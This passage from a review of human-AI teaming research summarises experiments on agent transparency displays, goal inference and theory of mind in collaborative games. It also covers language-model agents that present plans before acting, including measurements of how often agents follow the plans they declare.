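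Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that designers should be careful about extending the principle from small devices to agents. The experiment does not show whether the agent itself was the problem, because the researchers changed the type of automation and the location of the information together. An operator reading a separate screen to see what the program is about to do cannot also watch a pressure gauge. Repeating the third experiment with the program's next action shown on the ordinary plant displays would separate the two explanations.

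### Seventeen experiments compared

These mixed results are typical. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched three databases for experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. They found 1,575 different papers and kept 17, counting Skraaning and Jamieson's three experiments as one study. All 17 were published since 2014, and just over half involved military tasks.

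| Outcome | Better | No change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness (9 studies) | 5, at least in part | 4 | 0 |
| Workload | 4 | The rest of those that reported it | 2 |
| Accuracy of decisions | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Time to answer an agent's proposal | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The results are favourable overall, but these counts are a rough guide. They give a study with ten participants the same weight as one with 176, and a study can find "no change" because it was too small to detect one. Van de Merwe and colleagues could not calculate an average effect because the studies reported their statistics too inconsistently. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other people without experience of the work, and only four used experts. Two studies by the same research group, which tested similar drone displays, account for two of the four findings of lower workload and two of the five findings of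 better situation awareness.

Results also depend on how researchers measure awareness. In a simulated mission with a helicopter and drones, participants who saw the agent's reasons, forecasts and uncertainty did better on questions about the situation, but they did not rate their own awareness higher. Van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that such ratings reflect confidence more than knowledge.

The benefits were clearest when people responded to an agent's proposals. In that group, accuracy improved in three of the four studies that measured it, and none found higher workload. People who supervised an agent and sometimes took over also tended to do better, with the nuclear plant's start-up program as the main exception. There is little evidence for people who only watched, because five of the six studies did not measure performance.

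In both studies that found higher workload, the results suggest that reading was the cause. In one, each look at the display lasted longer after the researchers added symbols for the agent's motives, predictions and uncertainty. In the other, a robot moving along a track explained itself in text, and participants rated the task as more physically demanding. The researchers thought participants had counted the extra reading as physical effort.

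Skraaning and colleagues' assessment of the Army model is more sceptical than the review's assessment of transparency in general. They found that designers had put the same information at different levels in different displays, and sometimes within one display, so two experiments on "level 2" may have tested different things. They consider the evidence for the model's predictions unconvincing. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), a summary of two early experiments, is more favourable, reporting that transparency improved performance without necessarily adding workload. Trust rose with transparency but stopped rising when the display also showed uncertainty, which fits the prediction that people would trust an agent only as far as its abilities justify.

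In a later experiment, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship navigators interpret displays from a system that steers a ship clear of collisions and shallow water. More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload, though the researchers cautioned about the time people need to understand such a display. Because the participants were professional navigators, the results are better evidence about work on a ship's bridge than another experiment with students would be.

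### Two people and one agent

Operators often work in groups, and an agent's silence can affect how they see one another. In *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022), 38 students worked in pairs with an agent. Each team used past crime data from Denver to mark on a shared map where the city should send patrols and surveillance. The two students sat in separate rooms, talked over a video call and could see different types of crime data. In each six-minute round they placed 12 markers and the agent placed another 12, which the students could move but not delete.

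The agent was a script that imitated an AI and announced every marker it placed. In half the conditions, it also gave a reason and rated its certainty as high or medium. In the others, it gave no reason and listed its certainty as unknown. The researchers also varied the agent's reliability. Each team played eight rounds.

| Effect of withholding reasons and certainty | Change | p |
|---|---|---|
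| Trust in the agent | −0.30 points | < 0.001 |
| Agent's markers left in place, out of 12 | −0.34 | 0.092 |
| Time before moving one of the agent's markers | −3.7 s | 0.543 |
| Mental demand, 0 to 20 | +0.30 | 0.128 |
| Trust in the human teammate | −0.13 points | 0.012 |
| Rating of the team's coordination and cohesion | −0.15 points | 0.001 |

People trusted the agent less when it gave no reasons, but they did not overrule it significantly more often. Given the margin of error, the difference could be anywhere from zero to about three-quarters of a marker per round, so giving reasons may have changed behaviour slightly.

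The drop in trust between the two humans is more surprising, since their own communication had not changed. The agent's reasons may have given them something to discuss, or people who felt less sure of the map may have rated everything lower. The ratings are consistent with both explanations.

### Pilots with four tasks at once

The strongest recent evidence against showing operators more about the AI comes from another Army laboratory. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (November 2025), Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 Army aviators on a computer task that combines four jobs, such as monitoring a system. A program estimated each aviator's workload and could take over part of the work. The study compared a transparent display, which showed the program's state and reasons, with an opaque one that showed neither. The aviators chose when to hand over a task in half of the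 sessions, and the program took it over in the other half.

Transparent displays increased workload (p = 0.002). The effect size implies that workload rose for roughly three in four aviators. The aviators also understood and anticipated the situation better with the opaque display (p = 0.005), the opposite of what the three-level model predicts. Transparency alone did not significantly affect trust (p = 0.098). Trust depended mainly on whether the aviators had chosen to hand over the task, as did their understanding of the situation after the transfer.

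Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, with explanations in selected phases of a flight or on request. Their finding resembles that for the expert Minecraft players, who built more slowly with explanations on the screen, but they also measured a rise in workload. Because the transparent display combined the program's state with its reasons, the experiment cannot show whether a brief notice of the program's next action would have done the same harm. Letting operators choose when to see explanations might reduce their workload, even though it did not make Tatasciore's participants more accurate.

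Hiding automation can also be dangerous, because operators cannot ask a system for an explanation if they do not know it exists. Skraaning and colleagues discuss the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which an automatic function named MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down. They cite emails between the developers and the regulator as evidence that the designers deliberately made MCAS run unnoticed in the background.

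Explaining an agent before work starts avoids some of this conflict, because it takes no attention away from the task. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) told some participants in advance which features of a situation an imperfect collision-avoidance aid used for its advice. These participants followed the aid more often and performed better. This does not prove that they had learned to spot its mistakes, because following an aid that is right more often than its user will raise the user's score even if the user cannot tell good advice from bad.

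### When the agent does not wait

Some forms of supervision give people more time to think than others. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) had 41 people oversee four drones that photographed soldiers and had to classify them as friend, enemy or neither. With "advice", the drone suggested an answer and the person entered one. With "consent", the drone filled in its answer and the person confirmed or changed it. With "veto", the drone recorded its answer at once and the person could then correct it. Advice and consent delay the work until the person responds, while under veto the drone's mistakes remain unless someone notices them.

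In Mercado's task, the agent stated its plan and the participant had to decide whether it was right. Better answers are therefore evidence of better judgement of the plan, not better prediction of the agent's actions, and the time participants took to answer does not measure coordination time. In *Overcooked*, by contrast, a cook acts without waiting for approval, so its partner has to predict where it will go and choose a compatible action before they meet.

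Mistakes also waste more time in some settings than in others. Suppose that reading an agent's reasons takes 10 seconds and raises the chance of a correct decision from 80% to 88%. If sending the wrong vehicle wastes five minutes, reading the reasons saves 0.08 × 300 = 24 seconds on average, more than twice the time it takes to read them. If a mistake in a kitchen causes a collision that wastes four seconds, reading them saves 0.08 × 4 = 0.32 seconds, far less than the reading time. The same explanation can therefore be worth reading for an operator, or for someone asked to approve a language model's plan, but not for a cook.

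The findings on where to put information probably carry over to operators. Nuclear crews benefited from information shown beside the component it described, but not from separate screens showing a program's activities. Wang and colleagues likewise drew their arrows on the kitchen floor, where the player was already looking. Lyons and colleagues note that members of good human teams also pass on information before a teammate needs it. An explanation that arrives after a collision is too late for a cook, but an operator can often postpone a decision until the explanation arrives.

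Some supervisory experiments showed people an agent's intentions while both were working. In one experiment reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, participants monitoring an automated wingman reported less mental effort when it communicated that it intended to support them and correct their errors. The participants only watched, so the experiment could not show whether knowing these intentions would have helped them fly better.

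Two drone studies from one research group come closest to joint action, because participants searched for targets and steered drones away from hazards themselves. Their situation awareness improved when the display showed where a drone had been, where it was and where it was going. Operators with the more transparent displays also reported less workload, began evasive manoeuvres sooner and found more targets. But the drones also sent messages about their abilities. One such message asked the operator to control altitude and speed because the drone could follow the flight path by itself. Operators may therefore have saved some of the time because they knew which jobs a drone could not do, rather than because they saw where it would fly.

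## A tool-fetching game in which the AI shows what it thinks you want

Someone using an AI assistant wants to know whether it has understood them. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025), Yotam Amitai, Reuth Mirsky and Ofra Amir tested whether people work better with an AI when they can see which goal it has inferred for them.

The game takes place on a grid with four numbered stations. The person plays a worker who has to walk to one of them, and the AI plays a fetcher that has to collect the right tool from a toolbox and bring it there. The fetcher doesn't know which station is the goal and the worker can't tell it, so it has to infer the goal from the worker's path. The score is the number of steps until both players are at the station, so lower is better.

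### From a step to a guess

Whenever the worker steps away from a station, the AI multiplies that station's probability by 0.05. It then rescales all four probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose the stations are in the four corners of the grid, each with a probability of 25%, and the worker steps to the right. The probabilities of the two stations on the left drop to 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125, while those of the two on the right stay at 0.25. The total is now 0.525. Dividing each probability by this total gives 47.6% for each station on the right and 2.4% for each station on the left.

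The AI treats a station as the goal once its probability exceeds 95%. When several stations are tied as most likely, the AI moves in a direction that suits all of them, or waits if there is none. No probability reaches zero, so the AI can still find the right station if the worker takes a wrong turn.

The order of the worker's steps affects how soon the AI can commit. In this invented layout, the goal is four steps to the right and four steps up. If the worker takes all four steps right first, two stations remain equally likely until the fifth step. If the worker alternates between right and up, the goal's probability reaches 91% after two steps and just passes 95% after three. Both routes are eight steps long, so the worker can make their goal clear sooner without walking further.

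### No fewer steps with the display

One group of participants never saw which stations the AI still considered possible, another always saw them, and a third could press a button to see them. Everyone played four scenarios of increasing difficulty, three times each. The analysis covers 279 of the 313 people recruited.

The groups did not differ significantly in how many steps they took (p = 0.965) or how long they took (p = 0.928). The test statistic implies that the display accounted for about 0.03% of the variation in steps. If the groups were about equal in size, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, so a large benefit is unlikely. Ratings of satisfaction (p = 0.11) and workload (p = 0.235) did not differ significantly either.

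People described different strategies. Among those without the display, 40% emphasised signalling their goal early. Among those who always had it, 45% focused on saving the AI steps, and 49% mentioned deliberately trying to influence it. Half of those with the button relied on trial and error. ChatGPT sorted these written answers into themes and one researcher checked them, but the paper reports no significance tests for the percentages. Amitai and colleagues conclude that the display improved how people perceived the collaboration. This conclusion rests on the written answers, since the satisfaction ratings do not support it.

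### Why seeing the guess did not help

The researchers suggest that interpreting the display may have briefly overloaded people at critical moments, even though average workload did not rise. An experiment in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) gives this idea some support. People shared a workspace with a language-model agent designed to infer its partner's state. Teams did worse when the person and the agent could both send messages, and most participants thought talking added to their burden.

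But even without a display, the AI's movement revealed much of its belief. If it waited, it was probably still unsure, and if it set off for a toolbox, it had probably settled on a station. About 65% of participants noticed that it responded to the worker's direction. Still, 40% of participants without the display described its movement as random or inefficient.

The display also gave people little new to act on. Workers already knew their own goal, and whatever the AI believed, their best response was usually to keep walking towards their station by a route that ruled out the other stations. Workers who did this from the start learned from the display only that it was working.

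Seeing an AI's guess is more useful when it shows people that they can stop working. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024) studied this in shared control, where a person and a program steer a robot arm together. In half the trials, a display showed the program's probability for each possible target as a percentage. When they saw these percentages, the 25 people in an online version were more willing to let the robot continue by itself, and the 10 people who steered a real arm used the controls less (p < 0.005 for both). The second p-value is probably too low, because the test counts each person three times.

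Hoegerman and colleagues then changed the robot to treat its guess about what the user wants as probably right if the user can see the guess and lets go of the controls. With this rule, 12 people needed fewer inputs in three kitchen tasks than with the standard method. The new method also gave the robot more control whenever the person let go, which may explain part of the reduction.

People also have to notice the display. In *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (Mullen, Mosier and colleagues, 2021), 10 people guided a robot arm while playing a game on a screen that faced another way. Showing the robot's likely goals in augmented reality instead of on the game's screen did not reduce the time people spent steering (p = 0.55). Adding a wristband that squeezed and vibrated when the robot needed guidance reduced that time (p < 0.01).

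### A robot that acts on its guess

The AI in the tool-fetching game inferred the person's goal in all three groups, so the experiment does not show whether the inference itself was useful. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested whether inferring a person's goal helps, with 196 people online. Each person worked with a virtual robot to complete five or six tasks spread across a screen. Either partner could do some of the tasks alone, and the others needed both at once. The person clicked on a task, and their figure moved to it along a curved path.

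Each participant worked with three robots. The fixed robot kept to its original plan unless the plan became impossible. The reactive robot replanned each time the person reached a task, and the predictive robot replanned while the person was still on the way. The predictive robot received the person's choice of task directly for half of the participants and inferred it from their path for the rest.

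| Robot | Time saved per round | How often both partners went for the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | – | 18.1% |
| Reactive | 0.52 s compared with fixed | 14.6% |
| Predictive, inferring the choice | 0.47 s compared with reactive | 8.6% |
| Predictive, receiving the choice | 0.69 s compared with reactive | 1.5% |

The inferring robot inferred the wrong task about 27% of the time, yet it achieved about two-thirds of the gain from perfect knowledge. It kept updating its plan, so a wrong guess lasted only until the person's path became clearer. People preferred the predictive robots and rated them as more capable, trustworthy and perceptive. The language models in the household tasks, by contrast, did worse when they had to predict their partner.

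The clock stopped while people chose a task, so these savings exclude any effect on thinking time. The researchers also selected layouts where they expected the reactive and predictive robots to perform differently, some favouring one and some the other. The gain could be larger or smaller in an ordinary set of tasks.

### Planning around what people believe

While an AI is guessing a person's goal, the person may be guessing the AI's. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, give the example of two partners who need a fire extinguisher and a hydrant to put out a fire. If the AI assumes that the person will take the hydrant, which is nearer, regardless of what the AI does, it goes for the distant extinguisher, and the slower partner needs 12 steps. If the AI immediately heads for the hydrant instead, the person can see this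 and fetch the extinguisher, and the slower partner needs only nine steps.

Like the legible robot arm, this AI needs a model of how people interpret its moves. Yu and colleagues assume that the person gives each possible goal *g* a probability proportional to

λ(*g*) · π(*a*<sub>1</sub> | *s*<sub>1</sub>, *g*) · π(*a*<sub>2</sub> | *s*<sub>2</sub>, *g*) · …

Here λ(*g*) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and π(*a* | *s*, *g*) is how likely the person thinks an agent with that goal is to make move *a* in situation *s*. Suppose the AI could be heading for a star or a triangle, and both seem equally likely. The person expects an agent heading for the star to go up 70% of the time, and one heading for the triangle to go up 20% of the time. After one step up, the person gives the star a probability of 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or 78%. After a second step up, this rises to 92%.

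The researchers estimated π from the recorded moves of 190 people, assuming that people expect an AI to move roughly as a person would. A neural network trained on these moves correctly predicted 79% of the moves made by people who were not in its training data. Predicting that everyone would take the shortest path was correct for only 45% of moves.

In the main experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five AIs. The person and the AI could each reach a different star and a different triangle. They could not communicate, and they earned points only if both reached the same kind of shape without colliding. The AI trained with the model of people's beliefs did best, and did significantly better than one trained only with a model of how people move (p < 0.0001).

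In one layout, the AI moved up at the start to signal that it was going for the star, and 10 of 12 people also reached the star. An AI trained only with copies of itself moved down, which did not reveal its goal, and only 5 of 13 people matched it. The researchers chose this layout to illustrate the difference. In another layout, most of the AIs waited for the person to show a preference, and these two AIs performed about equally well.

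The AI with the belief model also did better in a version with 300 people, where the two players moved on separate grids and could not collide. Avoiding collisions therefore cannot explain the gain. In both versions, people needed to know the AI's goal to choose their own, whereas the worker in the tool-fetching game already had a goal.

An assistant may also need to notice when its partner is mistaken about their surroundings. In *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (2025), Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues tested a robot that tracks where people believe objects are and in what order they want them. In a study with 110 people, this tracking made the robot's behaviour more transparent and reduced misunderstandings.

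### A deeper model that predicted people badly

Modelling a partner in more depth does not help if the model is wrong. *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind* (Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez, 2025) compared two agents in a rescue game. In each of 90 rounds, a medic and a firefighter each chose one of two burning rooms. In some rounds they could save more people by entering the same room, where the firefighter could suppress the fire for the medic, and in others by splitting up.

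The simpler agent learned which of its own choices worked and ignored its partner. The deeper agent assumed its partner was a simple agent, predicted the partner's choice and picked the best response. In simulations, pairs with one agent of each type did best, especially in rounds where the two agents should split up.

With 194 people, this advantage disappeared. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible result in each round) to 1 (the best), teams averaged 0.64 with the deeper agent and 0.65 with the simpler one. Teams with an agent that chose at random averaged 0.54, and those with an optimal partner averaged 0.86, so a better partner could have raised the score considerably.

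The deeper agent's model matched at most 65% of people's choices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing randomly between two rooms. When Seow and colleagues fitted the model to each person's choices, accuracy rose to 80% within five blocks of three rounds. They then replayed the recorded games with the fitted models, and the deeper agent did better in rounds where the partners should split up. But people's choices were fixed in these replays, so the simulation could not show how they would have responded to a different partner. The original experiment also hid the AI's choices from participants, so they could not learn to predict them.

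Coordination can also fail when agents overestimate how much their partners will adapt. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes two language-model agents that have to coordinate their choices. After a failed round, each predicts that the other will switch, so both keep their original choices and fail again.

### Predictable teammates and successful teams

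If predicting a partner helps a team, teams whose members are easier to predict should do better. Qin, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Physiologically-Informed Predictability of a Teammate's Future Actions Forecasts Team Performance*, found such a correlation in all-human teams. Each team of three steered a virtual spacecraft through a series of rings. One person controlled left and right, another up and down, and the third speed, and each had a different, partial view.

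A neural network received one second of data on the spacecraft's path and on two of the pilots, including their brain activity, pupil size and use of the controls. It predicted what the third pilot would do with the controls during the half second before the next ring. Across ten teams, more accurate predictions were associated with more rings passed (p < 0.001).

Qin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that members of better teams anticipate each other. But the network made the predictions, and nobody tested whether the teammates could make them too. A team that flies well may also follow a smoother path and need corrections that form a more regular pattern, which would make its members easier to predict. Teams passed more rings over three practice sessions while their predictability hardly changed (p = 0.888), so greater predictability does not seem to explain their improvement.

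These results may not carry over to teams with an AI. In *Teaming with AI* (2025), Qin and Sajda replaced one pilot with a supposed AI that a human expert secretly controlled. These teams passed fewer rings than all-human teams. The participants talked less and used their controls more, although the supposed AI used its controls about as often as a human pilot did.

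## Language-model agents that show a plan before acting

A language-model agent can describe its intentions in ordinary sentences before it acts. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor do this in a "plan mode". The agent reads the user's files, asks about anything unclear and writes a list of steps. It starts editing only after the user approves the list. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) surveyed five tools with such a mode in June 2026. All five asked questions before planning, but none let users edit a step directly or run only the first few steps.

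A live display such as Wang's arrows in the cooking game covers the next 0.6 seconds and is useless once the agent has moved. A written plan may cover an hour of work, and the agent waits while the user reads it. The user often does nothing while the agent works, so there are no collisions to avoid. Like an operator supervising drones, the user reads the plan to decide whether the agent should go ahead, not to choose a matching move. The plan saves time mainly if it lets the user catch a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it.

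### Slower to start, less to correct

Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft built a plan mode for Excel and tested it on 24 people who used spreadsheets regularly. Each person did one task with plan mode and a similar one with an agent that used the same language model but started editing immediately. Some people created a budget and a weekly schedule. Others searched large tables for a film to watch and a holiday to take. The plans had at most seven steps of one sentence each and left out technical details.

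| Average per task | With plan mode | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10.4 min | 8.8 min |
| Messages or other turns by the user | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Turns spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Different requirements the user stated | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Text the model generated | 11,000 tokens | 17,000 tokens |

Plan mode saved less than one round of refinement per task but added about two and a half turns elsewhere, so people took 18% longer overall. The finished workbooks had similar contents, although budgets made without plan mode had more tables. Almost everyone was very satisfied with the result (22 people with plan mode and 23 without).

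Most people preferred plan mode to the other tool on nearly every question about creativity and collaboration. The preference was strongest among those who created something from scratch. Nine people who stated many requirements at the start enjoyed the other tool more, perhaps because they had already done the planning themselves. The ratings may slightly overstate the preference for plan mode, because it came with a longer tutorial and one of plan mode's developers ran every session and asked people to explain their answers.

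The tasks were also short. If an agent takes ten minutes to build a workbook, correcting it afterwards wastes little time. A coding agent that works for hours in the wrong direction wastes much more, so the extra minute and a half might be worthwhile.

### The questions did more than the plan

Plan mode combined a plan with clarifying questions, and the experiment didn't test either one alone. The researchers recorded what prompted each requirement, which gives some idea of their separate effects. People answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and these answers supplied 44% of the requirements they stated in plan mode. Reading the plan prompted about 8%. The share of requirements that people stated after seeing the agent's edits was 14% with plan mode and 41% without it.

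Most of the 24 people accepted the first plan. Ten asked for a change, and only two edited the text of a step themselves. So the drop in later corrections probably came mostly from the questions. People can answer a question by supplying the missing fact, but to correct a plan they must first notice that something is missing.

The plan may have improved the ratings without changing the work. Fourteen people praised the option to edit or rearrange steps, but far fewer used it. Kumar and colleagues think people value control even when they do not use it. In the first ONERA experiment, too, a display made people feel better about the collaboration without improving its result. Testing the questions and the plan separately would show which of them people liked.

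### Six errands with good and bad plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5 for six simulated errands. The researchers deliberately included flawed plans. Half the participants could edit the plan, and the other half had to accept it. Within each half, some people then checked every action, while for the rest the assistant carried out the plan by itself.

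The table compares the two groups whose assistant acted on its own. The trust column covers both groups that could not edit the plan.

| Errand | First plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, no editing | Correct result, with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% | 10% |
| Paying a credit card | Flawed | 79–89% | 78% | 66% |
| Booking a TV repair | Flawed | 90–97% | 44% | 36% |
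| Setting alarms | Good | 94–97% | 95% | 75% |
| Booking flights | Good | 84–87% | 98% | 92% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% | 3% |

Editing the plan clearly helped with the currency trades and hurt with the alarms. The other differences could be due to chance. In the currency plan, the model had put both trades into one step. The assistant turned each step into one action, so it always missed a trade unless the user split the step in two. A tutorial had explained this rule, but few people applied it, and the plan looked correct when read as ordinary English.

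Editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans across all six errands. People who edited also found the work more demanding and felt less confident. Being able to change a plan may lead people to think it needs changing, even when it is already perfect and edits can only make it worse.

He and colleagues conclude that plausible plans misled people, since nearly everyone trusted the flawed ones. This is convincing for the currency trades, which never succeeded without editing, but less so for the credit card plan. The researchers counted trust in that plan as a mistake because the plan didn't get the top rating, but the assistant still got the right result 78% of the time.

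The trip to Japan had the opposite problem. Its plan earned the top rating, but the assistant usually picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Checking each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. Across all errands, 235 of the 717 attempts that started from a top-rated plan still ended in the wrong result. In about half of these failures, the assistant chose the right action but filled in a wrong detail. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action. GPT-3.5 was much weaker than the models of 2026, which probably make fewer such errors.

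The success rate ranged from 0% to 98%, while trust stayed between 79% and 97%. Reading these plans therefore gave people little idea of whether the agent would complete a task correctly. But people were asked only whether the plan *could* lead to a correct result, and a careful reader might say yes without expecting it to. None of the studies in this section asked people to read a plan or a reasoning trace and then predict the agent's next action. Such a test would need a second group that saw only the task, because people can often guess the steps of a task like booking a flight without reading a plan.

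Whether reading a plan saves time depends on how often the user catches a flaw. Suppose that reading takes two minutes and that an undetected flaw wastes 30. Reading then saves time on average if the user catches a flaw in more than one job in 15. If users catch only 15% of flawed plans, roughly the rate for the currency trades, more than 44% of plans would have to be flawed for reading to save time.

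Better editing tools might prevent some of the harm. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that draws the plan as a graph. A user can select a few steps and comment on them, and the program rewrites only those steps. In an ordinary chat, a request about one step may lead the model to rewrite others that the user had already approved.

### Too busy to read messages

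In a real-time task, the agent keeps acting while its partner reads. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, the 2024 experiment in which teams with two-way messaging scored lower, used a kitchen game where a person and an agent built on GPT-4o mini made burgers to order. The agent could write messages of up to ten words, such as "I will prepare the LettuceBurger", and the person could click buttons to send ready-made ones. Each of the 68 participants, divided into four groups, played three games with a version of the agent that tried to infer the person's habits and three with a version that did not.

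| Who could send messages | Best score with the inferring agent | Best score with the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 181 | 177 |
| Only the person | 169 | 176 |
| Only the agent | 170 | 169 |
| Both | 165 | 164 |

Each burger earned between 15 and 25 points, so teams with two-way messages scored lower by about the value of one low-scoring burger. Chance could have produced this gap, because it is only about half the usual spread between players and each group had 16 to 18 members. Still, the results make a large benefit from messages unlikely.

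Most people who could send messages sent fewer than one per game, because clicking a button took time away from cooking. Most of those who received messages found it hard to pay attention to them and watched what the agent did instead. Some who did read them said they avoided jobs the agent had already claimed. The information could therefore be useful, but it appeared in a chat box, away from the kitchen floor where people were looking.

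The messages may also have predicted the agent's actions poorly. Written rules controlled the agent's movements, with occasional instructions from the language model. A separate request to the model produced the messages from the game's recent history and some general guidelines. According to the paper's formulas, this request did not include the agent's next action, so nothing ensured that the agent would do what it had just announced.

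### Seeing the work instead of hearing about it

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when partners have time to read but may misunderstand each other. Common ground is what both partners in a conversation know and know they share. One partner saw a pattern of four tiles and described it in writing, and the other had to rebuild it from 24 similar-looking tiles. Forty people solved four of these puzzles with GPT-4.1, half as the describer and half as the builder. In half of the pairs, the describer also received a picture of the builder's progress after each of the builder's messages.

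Pairs in which the describer could see a picture of the current state of the work rebuilt the pattern correctly more often (p < 0.001). The picture didn't show anyone's intentions, but it let the describer spot a wrong tile and correct it. Pairs without the picture asked for clarification less often and corrected each other less often, whereas human pairs ask more questions to compensate.

The model's behaviour explains part of this. When one person asked "is that right?", GPT-4.1 replied that it could not see the person's progress and moved on to the next tile. In another pair, the person told the model to rotate a tile and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle. Pairs did not improve significantly over the four puzzles in either condition, although the same four tiles kept recurring.

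Some people did adapt to the model by using tiles' internal numbers after it mentioned one. This avoided ambiguity, but they had to look the numbers up or remember them. The study had ten people in each combination of role and view, and newer models have since overtaken the one it used, so it is more useful for learning how to detect misunderstandings than for estimating how often current agents cause them.

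### Do agents carry out the plans they write?

A user who approves a plan expects the agent to follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports how often agents do. Three language models each wrote a plan and then worked through the task in the usual loop of choosing an action and seeing the result. The plan stayed in the text the model received, but nothing forced the model to follow it. A program checked whether the agent had carried out every step in the stated order, ignoring any extra actions in between.

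The agents kept to their plans in 12% to 45% of runs on three sets of tasks (simulated housework, website navigation and software repair), depending on the model and the tasks. On a fourth set, which also used websites, they kept to them in 42% to 68% of runs. In the housework tasks, agents completed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps as written, but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven.

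Some decline is inevitable, because a longer plan has more steps that can go wrong. DeepSeek-V4 completed 37% of its four- and five-step plans, which implies a success rate of about 80% per step. At that rate, it would complete about 23% of six- and seven-step plans, and it actually completed 21%. The other two models did much worse than the same calculation predicts. Tasks that need long plans are probably harder in other ways too.

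This measure is strict, since one skipped step in a plan of seven counts as a failure, although the other six may have told the user a great deal. It is also imprecise. On 100 housework runs, the program's verdicts matched those of two human judges with a kappa of 0.31 and 0.34. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each judge finds that a quarter of runs followed the plan, they would agree on 62.5% of runs by chance, and a kappa of 0.33 means that they agree on about 75%. The two people agreed with each other only slightly more (kappa 0.35). So readers often disagree about whether an agent followed its written plan, even when they have the full record.

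Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four language models. Here the researchers supplied the plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and test the patch. The study therefore measures obedience to instructions, which is also what a user needs after editing a plan. The score combines three parts:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)<sup>1/3</sup>

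Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur, and order is the share that first occur in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has skipped half the plan, so its coverage and order are both 0.5. Its fidelity is 1 because it adds no phases, and the agent still scores 0.63 overall.

On this lenient scale, Devstral-small scored about 0.9, DeepSeek-V3 about 0.8 and GPT-5 mini about 0.75 when the plan also asked for a closing summary, a request that barely affected their scores. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy, so someone who knew this habit could predict its behaviour better from the bug's difficulty than from the plan. When the researchers told the agents to patch first and reproduce the bug afterwards, Devstral-small often reproduced it first anyway. It also went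 through most of the standard phases when it had no plan.

### Why an honest plan can be a poor forecast

An agent can depart from its plan without having hidden its intentions. The plan can accurately describe what the agent would do if nothing unexpected happened, then fail when a file is missing or a test fails. Some agents are also designed to replan as they work. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes a search agent that makes a plan, then up to four tool calls, before planning again. The paper evaluates the first plan separately from later ones. This matters because an agent can follow each revised plan and still end up far from the one the user approved.

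Oota and colleagues' results for the housework tasks show what this flexibility is worth:

| Model | Success with a plan it may ignore | Success with a fixed plan | Success when it replans after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Qwen3.6 | 54% | 55% | 66% |
| Gemma 4 | 15% | 52% | 55% |

Replanning after each step worked best for all three models, so holding an agent to its original plan would make it more predictable but also more likely to fail. In software repair, keeping the original plan worked better for two of the three models, so the trade-off depends on the task. DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose much further, from 48% to 92%, when it made several plans, carried out each one separately and kept the best result. However, the user could not tell from any single plan what the final result would be, and this method is unsuitable for actions that can't be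 undone, such as bank transfers.

An agent can also stop following a plan that is still sound. As it works, error messages and file contents accumulate in the text it processes, and the plan becomes a small part of that text. Liu and colleagues tested this by repeating the plan every five steps. The reminders made DeepSeek-V3 follow the plan more closely and improved success rates across the models. An agent may also stop before finishing its plan. Even programs that forced the models to follow a fixed plan in order completed it in only 54% to 73% of housework tasks before reaching a limit on the number of actions.

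Reasoning written just before an action has less time to go out of date than a plan for the whole task, but it can still mislead. In the household tasks with two language models, requiring the models to make a prediction led them to write about their partners far more often, but the teams usually did worse.

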